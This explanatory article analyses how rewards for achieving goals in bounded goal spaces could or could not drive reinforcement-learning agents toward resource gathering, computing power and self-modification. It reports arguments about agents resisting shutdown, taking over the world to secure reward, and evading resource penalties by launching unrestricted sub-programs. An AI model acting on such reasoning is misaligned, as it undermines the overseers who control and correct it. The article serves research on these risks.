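# How far rewards for achieving goals can drive an AI agent to grow more capable when its goal space is bounded

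## What is a competence reward, and when is its goal space bounded?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The part of the agent that picks actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The total usually covers an episode, a stretch of interaction after which the environment resets. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, so that the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

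A competence reward is one an agent gets for achieving goals, or for improving at achieving them, whatever use the goals have. In most applications, by contrast, the reward stands for something a user wants, such as a won game or a delivered parcel. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use competence rewards so that agents build up skills before anyone has a task for them. Whether the same reward could also drive an agent to gather resources, acquire computing power or rewrite itself depends largely on the agent's goal space, the set of goals it can receive or set itself. A goal space is bounded when designers fix its possible goals in advance, or when the goals stay within what the agent has already experienced.

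### Rewards for prediction and rewards for control

Competence rewards are a type of what psychologists and roboticists call intrinsic motivation. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) defines intrinsic motivations by contrast with extrinsic ones. Hunger is extrinsic because it drives an animal toward a material resource. The equivalent in a robot is a signal that measures how far the robot has accomplished its user's goals. An intrinsic motivation measures the agent's own knowledge or skill, which becomes useful only later.

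The two also differ in timing. Hunger comes back whenever blood sugar falls, whereas an intrinsic motivation tied to one piece of knowledge or skill tends to disappear once the agent has acquired it, and to return only if the agent forgets it. This suggests that such rewards can saturate, meaning that further capability earns no further reward. The suggestion is strongest for rewards that track improvement, since a reward for the level of competence keeps arriving after the agent has mastered a goal, though it stops growing.

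*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) divides intrinsic rewards into rewards for prediction and rewards for control. An agent earns prediction rewards, which need no goals, when it meets something new or surprising or learns to predict better. Control rewards are the competence rewards, and they cannot be defined without goals. The classification is still in use. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) sorts 20 algorithms into curiosity, entropy and competency methods and compares the trained agents with brain recordings from fruit flies. A competency method that learns a set of clearly distinguishable behaviours matched the recordings best.

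*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of "competence" that psychologists have conflated: noticing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at a task, and growing in capacity. As used here, a competence reward covers task performance and growth. This excludes rewards for merely having effects, which need not involve goals. For example, one method the paper cites sets no target and rewards the size of the change an action makes in the agent's observations, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the resulting state.

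### Goals on a robot arm

A reward for achieving goals needs a definition of a goal that a program can use. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The first part, z_g, is a compact representation of the goal, such as a list of coordinates or an encoded sentence. The second, R_g, is the goal-achievement function, which scores whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached the goal. The agent needs both because its policy uses z_g to choose actions suited to the goal and learns from the scores R_g gives.

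For example, Farama's *Pick And Place* describes a simulated task in which a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper must move a single block, which starts on a table, to a chosen position. The goal z_g is the three coordinates of that position. R_g returns 0 when the block is within 5 centimetres of it and −1 otherwise. An alternative reward returns minus the distance, so it rises smoothly toward 0 as the block gets closer.

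The arm's goal space is the set of possible targets. The software draws each target from a box around the gripper's starting point, which is 30 centimetres by 30 centimetres across and extends from the block's resting height to 45 centimetres above it. The box contains infinitely many points, so a bounded goal space can be infinite. The 5-centimetre tolerance makes this one finite for practical purposes, because a grid of 225 block positions, five by five by nine, would pass the test for every target in the box. A bounded goal space can also be very large. Colas and colleagues treat the set of goals that engineers defined for a multiplayer simulated world as bounded. Each goal in that set is a logical formula built from relations such as "near" and "holding". Goals can also come from experience. For example, the arm might record every place where the block has come to rest and take its targets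 from that record.

The goal generator is the part of the system that chooses the next target. Farama's generator draws targets uniformly at random. A more sophisticated one would follow the arm's learning progress, which is the change in its success rate on a goal over a stretch of practice. Suppose the arm succeeds on 20% of its attempts at high targets and, a thousand attempts later, on 50%. Its learning progress is 0.3. Progress is close to zero on low targets that the arm already hits 98% of the time, and zero on targets that it never hits. A generator that favours high progress will set high targets until the arm has mastered them and then choose others. Many systems use the absolute value of the change, so that the generator also returns to goals at which the agent is getting worse.

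An agent that represents, generates, selects and pursues its own goals is autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas and colleagues apply the word broadly, to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, and treat learning representations and goal-achievement functions as more advanced stages. By that standard, the Farama arm is autotelic if its designers count the random draw of targets as part of the agent. Counting it that way changes neither how the arm moves nor the box the targets are drawn from, so we can't infer an agent's limits from the label alone.

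### Which part of the agent the reward trains

The policy and the goal generator often learn from different signals, so speaking loosely of "the agent's incentive" can mislead. In the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, for example, learning progress steers the choice of goals, typically through a bandit algorithm, which shifts choices toward options that have scored well. But the policy trains on R_g, which returns the same 0 when a block is in place whether or not the arm has improved since last week. The policy therefore has no incentive to raise learning progress, although people may describe the whole system as "motivated by learning progress".

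The split is sharper when the generator is itself a trained policy. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained two separate policies, Alice and Bob, on a simulated arm at a table. Alice moves objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same arrangement Alice did. He receives a reward of 1 for each object he puts in place and 5 more when all of them are in place. Alice receives 5 if Bob fails and nothing if he succeeds, with a bonus of 1 for a valid goal and a penalty of 3 for a goal with objects outside a fixed placement area.

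Bob's reward favours reaching more goals, while Alice's favours finding goals that Bob still cannot reach. If Bob learned to reproduce everything Alice can build inside the placement area, his reward would be at its maximum and she would lose the main part of hers. A statement about what "the system" gains from further capability would therefore be wrong about one of them.

Developers now train language models in similar pairs, with a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains the two roles at separate times. While the proposer learns, it holds the solver fixed and uses eight attempts per task only to estimate the solver's success rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common proposer reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time. The solver gets 1 for an answer that an automatic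 checker accepts and 0 otherwise. In the coding experiments of *CompassPlay*, the two roles share one set of weights, so training on either reward also changes the other role's behaviour, and nobody can confidently attribute an incentive to one role.

The safest rule is to attribute an incentive to the parameters that a reward trains. A random draw like Farama's has no such parameters, so the rule assigns it no incentive. Baldassarre points out that a signal can measure one component's knowledge but train another component, as when a memory system detects that an object is new and the detection drives a motor system to handle it. Letting an agent choose its own goals does not remove the designers' signal. In the earlier self-directed agents that *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reviews, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress.

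### Why agents with different goals might seek the same means

None of the targets in the arm's box involves money, processors or source code. Such things could matter to the arm only as instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help it achieve other goals. The three relevant here are resources, computing power and self-modification. Resources include energy, materials, tools and money. Computing power is also a resource, but it is listed separately because it can make the agent itself more capable. Self-modification means an agent changes its own code, weights, memory or learning procedure.

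The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, illustrated the point with a chess-playing robot. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, it plays better in every later game. More space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess. The robot also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess.

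The argument assumes that the robot chooses actions by predicting their effects, and that it values rewards from games far in the future. If its reward stopped at the end of the current game, a permanent improvement would be worth very little to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include better thinking, better technology and more resources, which an agent could use for computing power, among other things. He added that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and that an agent that can't expand easily may lose more by expanding than it gains. He expected better thinking to be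 very valuable at least in the special case of an agent whose final goals are "fairly unbounded" and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

The robot arm is very different from that case, but the same reasoning partly applies. A larger neural network might raise the arm's success rate from 95% to 99%, and the extra successes would earn reward. Whether this gives the policy a motive to obtain a larger network depends on what is bounded.

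### Five things that can be bounded

"Bounded" can refer to at least five different limits. The arm has all of them, and a designer could remove any one without removing the others.

The arm receives a reward of −1 or 0 at each step, so its total for a 50-step episode is between −50 and 0, however skilled it becomes. If the designer instead set the reward to 1 divided by the distance to the target, the targets would be the same, but the reward would have no upper limit, because each further decimal place of accuracy would multiply it by ten.

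The arm's targets lie in the box, but only because the generator's random draw keeps them near the table. Farama's specification gives each target coordinate a range from minus infinity to plus infinity. Whether a goal space is bounded depends on which goals the generator can produce, and the format in which the program stores a goal is a poor guide to that.

**What the agent can observe.** Apart from the target, the policy receives 25 numbers that describe the positions, rotations and velocities of the gripper and the block. None of these numbers describes the computer the policy runs on, so the policy cannot detect an idle processor and plan to use it. Trial and error could still reinforce an action whose benefit the policy cannot observe.

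The arm's actions limit what it can affect. Each action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three shift the gripper, and the fourth opens or closes it. Even a policy with a perfect model of the processor market could not place an order through these four numbers. Giving the arm a network connection would remove this limit without changing the box of targets.

The arm's rewards add up over 50 steps, which last two seconds because it acts 25 times a second. Effort that takes longer than that to increase reward has no value to the policy. The cutoff is a single setting in the code, and Farama describes the task itself as continuing, with an infinite horizon. Without a cutoff or a discount, even tiny rewards per step can add up without limit.

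The last two bounds can work together. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that sits in a sealed room with a human operator and communicates by text. It receives rewards between 0 and 1 and maximises only those of the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. Power in the outside world would therefore come too late to increase its reward. If the door could open mid-episode, events outside might affect the agent's rewards before they were final, giving it a reason to influence those events. The agent might also use the current episode to prepare a takeover if it counted rewards from later episodes. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) adds that the agent must also believe that outside interventions are useless, since it plans with its own model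 of the world.

The set of goals in this design is very broad, because the operator may set any task that fits into text. The design's protection does not come from the low ceiling on each reward either. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable ordinary reinforcement learner to take over the world to secure maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime, and a maximum of 1 per step would not change that.

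Disputes over whether bounded agents seek power often depend on which of these limits a writer means. Colas and colleagues use "pre-defined bounded space" to refer to the set of goals, and they regard the bound as a shortcoming because it restricts what an agent can discover. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness* describes any power its agent would seek as "bounded in scope", meaning that the agent's actions have limited reach. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose final goals concern only a small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to harvest resources far beyond that volume, to compute better uses for the space inside and build stronger defences around it. The boundary applies to that agent's goals but not to its actions or time horizon. The same would be true of a robot arm with the same box of targets, a network connection and no time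 limit.

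## How much reward, and how much capability, can a fixed set of goals call for?

The limit on reward is the easiest of the five to calculate. Suppose a goal-achievement function returns 1 if the agent reaches the goal during an episode and 0 otherwise, and let P(g) be the probability that the policy achieves goal g. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to pursue goals in a text-based world and defines the training objective as the average of P(g) over the goal space, with every goal equally likely. No probability can exceed 1, so the average cannot either, whether the space contains ten goals, ten million, or the infinitely many targets in the robot arm's box.

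The achievable maximum may be lower than 1. If a tenth of the targets were out of the arm's reach, no policy could average more than 0.9. An agent that already averages 0.95 can gain at most another 0.05 per episode, however it changes its hardware, code or training.

### Why rewards for improvement run out

A reward for success can arrive in every episode for as long as the agent runs, so its lifetime total has no limit. A reward for learning progress does have one. Let P₀ be the agent's success rate on one goal at the start, and let P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₙ be its rates after successive stretches of practice. Progress over the first stretch is P₁ − P₀, over the second P₂ − P₁, and so on. The total is

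(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁) = Pₙ − P₀.

The changes in a goal's success rate form a telescoping sum: the intermediate rates cancel, leaving the final rate minus the initial one. Suppose the arm's success rate on high targets goes from 0.2 to 0.5, falls to 0.4 and then rises to 0.9. Its progress is 0.3, then −0.1, then 0.5, which adds up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. The largest possible total is 1, for a goal that the agent could never reach at first and always reaches at the end. A thousand goals can therefore yield at most 1,000 over the agent's life.

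The cancellation is exact only if the stretches do not overlap. If a system instead compared the current rate after every episode with the rate k episodes earlier, it would count each gain up to k times, but the lifetime total for a goal would still be at most k. Discounting also gives the agent no reason to forget a goal in order to relearn it, because it would lose reward now and regain the same amount later, when it is worth less.

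### The forgetting loophole

The argument fails if the reward is the absolute value of the change, because losses then add to the total instead of cancelling gains. An arm whose success rate alternates between 0 and 1 would earn 1 in every stretch of practice. After 100 stretches it would have earned 100, although it would be no better than after the first. A reward that counted only gains would have the same flaw, though the arm would earn half as much.

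Measurement error can have a similar effect. Suppose the arm's true success rate stays at 50% and the system estimates it from ten attempts at a time. Two successive estimates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, so the system would keep earning an absolute-value reward even though the true rate had not changed.

Most systems that use absolute progress avoid the problem because they use it only to choose goals. In CURIOUS, a system that trains a simulated robot arm on several groups of goals, the probability of choosing group i is, as Lintunen and colleagues report,

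p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|),

where N is the number of groups, LPᵢ is the learning progress on group i, and ε is a setting between 0 and 1 that reserves some practice for every group. Only relative progress matters here. If progress doubled in every group, the choices would stay the same. Gaven and colleagues likewise use absolute progress only to choose goals, so their policy gains nothing by forgetting.

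The loophole would exist if a designer rewarded the policy for absolute progress, or used reinforcement learning to train a goal generator to maximise the lifetime sum. Neural networks often lose skills they stop practising, so such a generator could alternate forever between two groups of goals that interfere with each other. Its reward would have no limit, but would provide no incentive to make the agent more capable than the cycle requires. An unlimited reward is therefore not enough to produce an unlimited drive toward capability.

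### Rewards for skills that can be told apart

Some competence rewards need no list of targets. The system draws a code z, for instance a whole number from 1 to K, and gives it to the policy as its goal. The policy must behave in a way that makes the code easy to infer from the states the agent visits. Researchers call the policy's behaviour under one fixed code a skill. The main part of the goal-achievement function is a second network, the discriminator, which takes a state s and outputs q(z|s), its estimate of the probability that the code was z.

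Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, and Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, which introduced a method known as DIAYN, use rewards of the form

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability with which the system draws the code. With 50 equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.02 and −log p(z) is about 3.9. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, q is also 0.02 and the reward is 0. If it gives the right code a probability of one half, the reward is about 3.2. If it is certain and right, q is 1, log q is 0 and the reward is 3.9. It cannot go higher, because no probability exceeds 1.

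Information theory gives the same ceiling for the average. The reward is an estimate of the mutual information between codes and states,

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

H(Z), the entropy of the code, measures an observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing any state. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing the states reduces the observer's uncertainty. Entropy is the average of −log p(z), so when K codes are equally likely, each p(z) is 1/K and H(Z) is log K. H(Z|S) cannot fall below zero, which means complete certainty, so the mutual information is at most log K. An imperfect discriminator only lowers the average reward. For 50 skills, the ceiling is 3.9 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

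Drawing some codes more often than others cannot raise the ceiling on average reward. *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) points out that the entropy of N skills is largest, at log N, when all are equally likely. A rare code can earn more than log N in a single episode, but the common codes earn less. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the system learn which codes to draw, it came to favour a handful of skills, and the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten. Starting from 50 skills, that lowers the ceiling from 3.9 to 1.6.

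Adding skills raises the maximum reward slowly. Each doubling adds 0.69, so going from 50 skills to 5,000 raises it from 3.9 to 8.5. The total for an episode also depends on how often the reward is given. Gregor and colleagues give it once, at the final state. They tested their method on a grid where random pushes disturbed a fifth of the agent's moves. With 30 codes, the maximum was about 3.4, and the agent learned to finish in a different part of the grid for each code. DIAYN gives the reward at every step, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so the total with 50 skills is at most about 3,900 per episode. DIAYN also rewards the policy for acting randomly, and this bonus has its own maximum when the range of possible actions is limited.

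### Reaching the ceiling with little skill

DIAYN draws codes uniformly, so H(Z) is constant, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The policy can therefore increase the mutual information only by reducing H(Z|S), and once that reaches zero, this part of the reward has saturated. Reaching that point may take little capability. Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the best pair of skills for a square grid when the bonus for random action is left out. One skill stays in the top half and the other in the bottom half, which makes them perfectly distinguishable. They earn log 2, about 0.69, whether the grid has 16 squares or a million.

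Campos, Trott and colleagues (*Explore, Discover and Learn*, 2020) showed that such rewards can even discourage exploration. They calculated what an agent with N skills earns if the system estimates every probability perfectly from the agent's own experience. The agent can earn up to log N in a familiar state but earns 0 in one it has never visited. In a maze of rooms with narrow connections, most of the skills that existing methods learned went to different parts of the first room and reached no further than a policy with random weights.

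Mutual information measures whether skills differ, not how much. According to *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024), a neural network can easily detect small numerical differences, so skills that look almost identical can earn all the available reward. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives an example of two sets of skills with the same mutual information, one of which explores much better than the other.

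A designer can also reward distance. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) maps each state s to a point φ(s) in a small space, treats z as a direction in that space, and rewards each step from s to s′ with (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, the distance covered in direction z. Over an episode, these rewards also telescope, to (φ(last state) − φ(first state))·z, so wandering back and forth earns nothing. A constraint keeps the points for neighbouring states at most 1 apart, so if z has length 1, an episode of T steps earns at most T. The ceiling now depends on how far the agent can travel in an episode rather than on the number of skills. Using only camera images, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots trained with this reward learned a variety of ways to move, which earlier skill-discovery methods had not achieved.

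### Infinitely many skills

Gregor and colleagues also allow z to be a list of real numbers, which makes the number of codes K infinite and the bound of log K useless. But mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|Z). If there are finitely many distinguishable states, M, this is at most H(S), which is at most log M. If an observer can tell only which of the arm's 225 grid positions the block ended in, the reward at the end of an episode averages at most log 225, about 5.4, however many codes the designer provides. Gregor and colleagues describe the average reward as the logarithm of the number of different options the agent has, counting codes that lead to similar places as one option.

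Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that maximises mutual information in a world with M states learns at most M distinct skills, provided that the world meets a technical condition that rules out certain ties. Any further codes only duplicate those skills. In one of their examples, the world has three states and the agent learns only two skills. The number of policies that would be best for some task can be far larger, up to the number of actions raised to the power M. With 20 states and 5 actions, that maximum is about 95 trillion policies, compared with at most 20 skills.

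These limits assume finitely many states. If positions were continuous and an agent could set and measure them with perfect precision, a single position could encode unlimited information, and the mutual information would be infinite. Any noise makes it finite in a space of limited size. Each halving of the noise in all three coordinates of the block's position then adds about 2.1 nats, so greater precision would keep increasing the reward.

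### Many goals and hard goals

None of these ceilings measures how capable an agent must be to reach it. One goal space might contain a million positions for the block inside the arm's box, while another contains a single goal, to output the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. In both, average success is at most 1 and lifetime progress is at most 1 per goal. A single controller of modest size can handle all million positions, because moving the block to one point is almost the same task as moving it to the next. Lintunen and colleagues describe a similar advantage in a system whose goals are points in a continuous space, where an agent that has learned one goal can reuse parts of its policy for nearby goals.

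Factoring a large number may require an enormous amount of computation or a new algorithm, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The goal-achievement function can therefore be very simple even when the goal is very hard. The capability needed to achieve the goals in a goal space depends on how much they have in common and how difficult the hardest of them are, so the size of the space is a poor guide to it.

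### What deep goals require an agent to know

There is a precise theory of one kind of difficulty, that of goals with many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know about its environment to succeed at such goals. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state fully and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in one state leads to a particular next state, never change. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities.

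Their goals are built from simple conditions: something must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n such conditions is a goal of depth n, and a goal may also offer a choice between several sequences. The authors assume that the agent is deterministic and achieves every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. A δ of 0.1 means that where the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this one succeeds at least 72% of the time. They then prove that anyone who can query the policy can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

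√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with unknown probability P. The agent can choose between two goals that each involve pushing the door 100 times: having it open at most r times, or having it open more than r times. Its first action reveals its choice. A competent agent prefers "more than r" when r is low and "at most r" when r is high. If it switches at around r = 70, P must be around 0.7. An agent whose choices did not reflect P would switch in the wrong place and fail too often to satisfy the assumption.

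For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.011 at depth 5,000. Reducing this bound tenfold takes goals about a hundred times as deep. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate world model if the goals are deep enough.

The number of goals matters much less. The proof uses only n goals like those in the door example to estimate one transition probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals one step ahead, its policy need not place any useful bound on the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A one-step goal can be any set of state-action pairs, so a world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ such goals, more than 10³⁰. Mastering all of them requires less knowledge of the transition probabilities than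 succeeding at a few dozen deep goals.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world of that size. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals. The error in the recovered world model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

Later work has relaxed several of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partly observed environments, and shows that an agent needs to handle only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. The number of these goals grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers an environment's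 dynamics from the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and finds evidence that better performance goes with a more accurate model.

The theorem implies that a short, fixed list of deep goals can require knowledge that is useful far beyond the list, because an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. But the agent need only learn the parts of the environment that its goals involve. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that success on goals that test one transition guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition, while the agent may be completely wrong about others. The robot arm's targets may require it to know how blocks slide, but they give it no reason to learn anything about the computer that runs it.

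A finite environment also limits how much there is to know. With 20 states and 5 actions, the complete world model is a table of 2,000 probabilities, and deeper goals only require those probabilities to be more accurate. Using the table can still take a lot of computation. The rules of chess are an exact model of how each move changes the board, but playing well takes a lot of search. The theorem doesn't address this computation, since it shows that the policy encodes a world model but not whether the agent plans with it.

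If goals can be arbitrarily deep, there will always be some that an imperfect agent usually fails to achieve. Lu and colleagues prove this for deterministic policies that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. Unless such a policy is optimal, a deep enough goal can push its failure rate δ above any level short of 1. The reward an agent could gain by improving depends on how often it receives such goals. Suppose the goal generator chooses depth 1 half the time, depth 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Only about one goal in a million is then deeper than 20, so learning to achieve all of them would raise the agent's average success by less than 0.000001.

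## Does a ceiling on reward remove the reason to gather resources?

A ceiling on reward limits how much an agent can gain from resources, but an agent below the ceiling can still gain something. A robot arm that reaches 90% of its targets could earn up to 0.10 more reward per target with a better camera or a faster processor. Whether it has a reason to get one depends on how much reward it would give up to do so, which depends on the discount factor, the time limit and how certain the agent can be that it has succeeded.

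### Thought experiments about goals that can be finished

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) retell the story in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently. Its goal space has one member, and a single proof would complete the task. When Minsky proposed the case, nobody knew how long the search would take or whether a proof existed, so a machine that valued nothing else could always expect some benefit from searching faster.

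Bostrom described similar cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group, covers an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. In another version, the target is exactly one million paperclips. The agent might have hallucinated making them, or its memories might be false, so it keeps checking and building infrastructure to check with. The philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Bostrom on an agent that calculates the decimals of pi and so has reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources". Unlike making ten paperclips, that goal can never be completed, because pi has no last digit.

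Resources could help in several ways with a goal that can be finished. More computing power may raise the chance of success or bring it sooner. Spare parts and defences may protect a result from loss, and better instruments let the agent recheck it. Each of these benefits stops being worthwhile if the drawbacks of getting it are large enough.

### When a detour pays

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It can go straight for the goal, which takes 10 steps and works 90% of the time. Or it can first spend d steps gathering a resource, after which the same 10 steps work 99% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the two routes are worth

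direct: 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.814

detour: 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰⁺ᵈ.

A detour of 9 steps is worth about 0.818 and one of 10 steps about 0.810, so the agent gains from detours of up to 9 steps. If the agent already succeeds 99% of the time and the resource would raise this to 99.9%, even a one-step detour leaves it worse off, because the delay reduces the reward by 1% and the resource adds only 0.9%.

In general, if the resource raises the chance of success from p to p′, a detour pays when

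d < ln(p′/p) / (−ln γ).

| Success without the resource | Success with it | Discount factor per step | Longest detour that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 67 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 90 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 | no limit |

The ceiling on reward means that p′ cannot exceed 1. An agent that starts with a success rate of 0.90 and a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore never spend more than 10 steps on a detour, however many resources it gained. As its starting success rate approaches 1, the longest worthwhile detour shrinks to zero. But if the agent does not discount and the detour has no other drawback, any increase in its success rate makes the detour worthwhile, however small. A ceiling therefore restrains the agent only when delay or effort also counts against the detour.

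A time limit can also do this. If the agent must finish within 50 steps and only the final result counts, it can spend at most 40 of them on a detour before its 10-step task. Farama's standard reward for the arm is stricter because the arm loses 1 point for every step the block is out of place.

If the goals wait in a queue, a lasting resource that helps with every later goal justifies no longer a detour than a resource that helps with only one. The lasting resource multiplies the value of the whole queue by 0.99/0.90, but the detour delays the whole queue by d steps, so the longest worthwhile detour is still 9 steps.

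A ceiling on the reward for each goal doesn't cap reward per hour, so an agent can still gain from resources that make it faster. Suppose a resource leaves the success rate unchanged but cuts the time per goal from 10 steps to 5. For a single goal, the agent saves 5 steps, so it should spend no more than 4 on getting the resource. If a new goal arrives as soon as the agent finishes the last one, and the queue is endless, a detour of up to 71 steps is worthwhile, because the agent then completes twice as many goals in the same time. The arm can't reach more targets by moving the block faster, because it gets only one per episode.

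Protection can be valuable even when an agent already earns the maximum reward at every step. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each step that a block stays in place, and has a 1% chance at each step of losing the block for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total is about 50. Guards that cut the risk to 0.1% would raise the total to 91, a further tenfold cut would raise it to 99, and removing the risk entirely would raise it to 100. The agent therefore has a strong reason to get the first guards, a weaker reason to make the second improvement, and hardly any reason to go further.

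### Doubt that never quite disappears

Rechecking follows the same pattern. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has fewer than ten clips, and each check, with any repair that follows, cuts this chance to a tenth of what it was. The first check is worth 0.009 and the second 0.0009. All possible checks together are worth at most 0.01. If each check loses the agent 0.001 through electricity use or wear, the agent checks once and stops.

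Bostrom's agent keeps checking because its goal includes no penalty for checking. For it to keep gathering resources as well, two more conditions have to hold. First, the agent has to register ever smaller improvements in its chance of success. If it stores that chance as an ordinary 64-bit number, the computer will round it to exactly 1 after about fifteen tenfold reductions in the chance of failure. Second, further checking has to require more equipment. An agent could weigh the same ten clips on the same scale every morning without ever needing a second scale.

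The doubt also concerns the clips themselves, so an agent that values only the number its goal-achievement function returns has nothing to recheck once it receives that number. For example, the arm's reward for a step is final once the program scores that step. Such an agent might still have a reason to protect its future scores, which is the guarding problem.

These calculations assume that an agent has some reason to do anything that makes its goal even slightly more probable. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The assumption fits reinforcement learning well, since the standard objective there is expected total reward, but it fits less well with an agent that treats a 99% chance of success as good enough.

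### Agents that settle for good enough

An agent of that kind, called a satisficer, carries out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the proposal to Herbert Simon in 1956. With a threshold of 0.80, the direct route in the detour example is acceptable because it is worth about 0.814, so the agent has no reason to look for anything better.

A satisficer also has no reason to avoid plans that do better than its threshold requires. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, an agent that always takes the plan with the highest expected utility. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well as the satisficer, so if any ordinary plan would meet the threshold, becoming a maximiser would too, provided the agent can do it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a related point about delegation, writing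 that building a powerful sub-agent that pursues the goal is "a surefire way to satisfice".

How likely this is depends on how the agent picks among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it finds, it will usually find a simple direct route before a way to redesign itself. But for a hard goal, direct routes may all fall short of the threshold, and building something cleverer is a general approach that the agent could try on any task.

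The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report on AI services that bounded tasks favour bounded means. People who order a piece of work usually want it by a certain date and within a budget. An AI system optimised for such a task would economise on time, computation and materials, because using more of them would worsen its performance. Anything it used to gather extra resources would therefore count against it. A satisficer that always chose the acceptable plan requiring the fewest resources would have little reason to use a maximiser.

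Armstrong's and Drexler's arguments can both be right, because Armstrong's concerns a threshold alone and Drexler's concerns tasks that also penalize resource use. Drexler's version protects only to the extent that the penalty covers all the resources used. If it covers the agent's own processor time but not that of a program it launches, the agent can reduce its penalty by delegating, and the new program may have neither a threshold nor a limit on resources.

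### What the theorem about power proves

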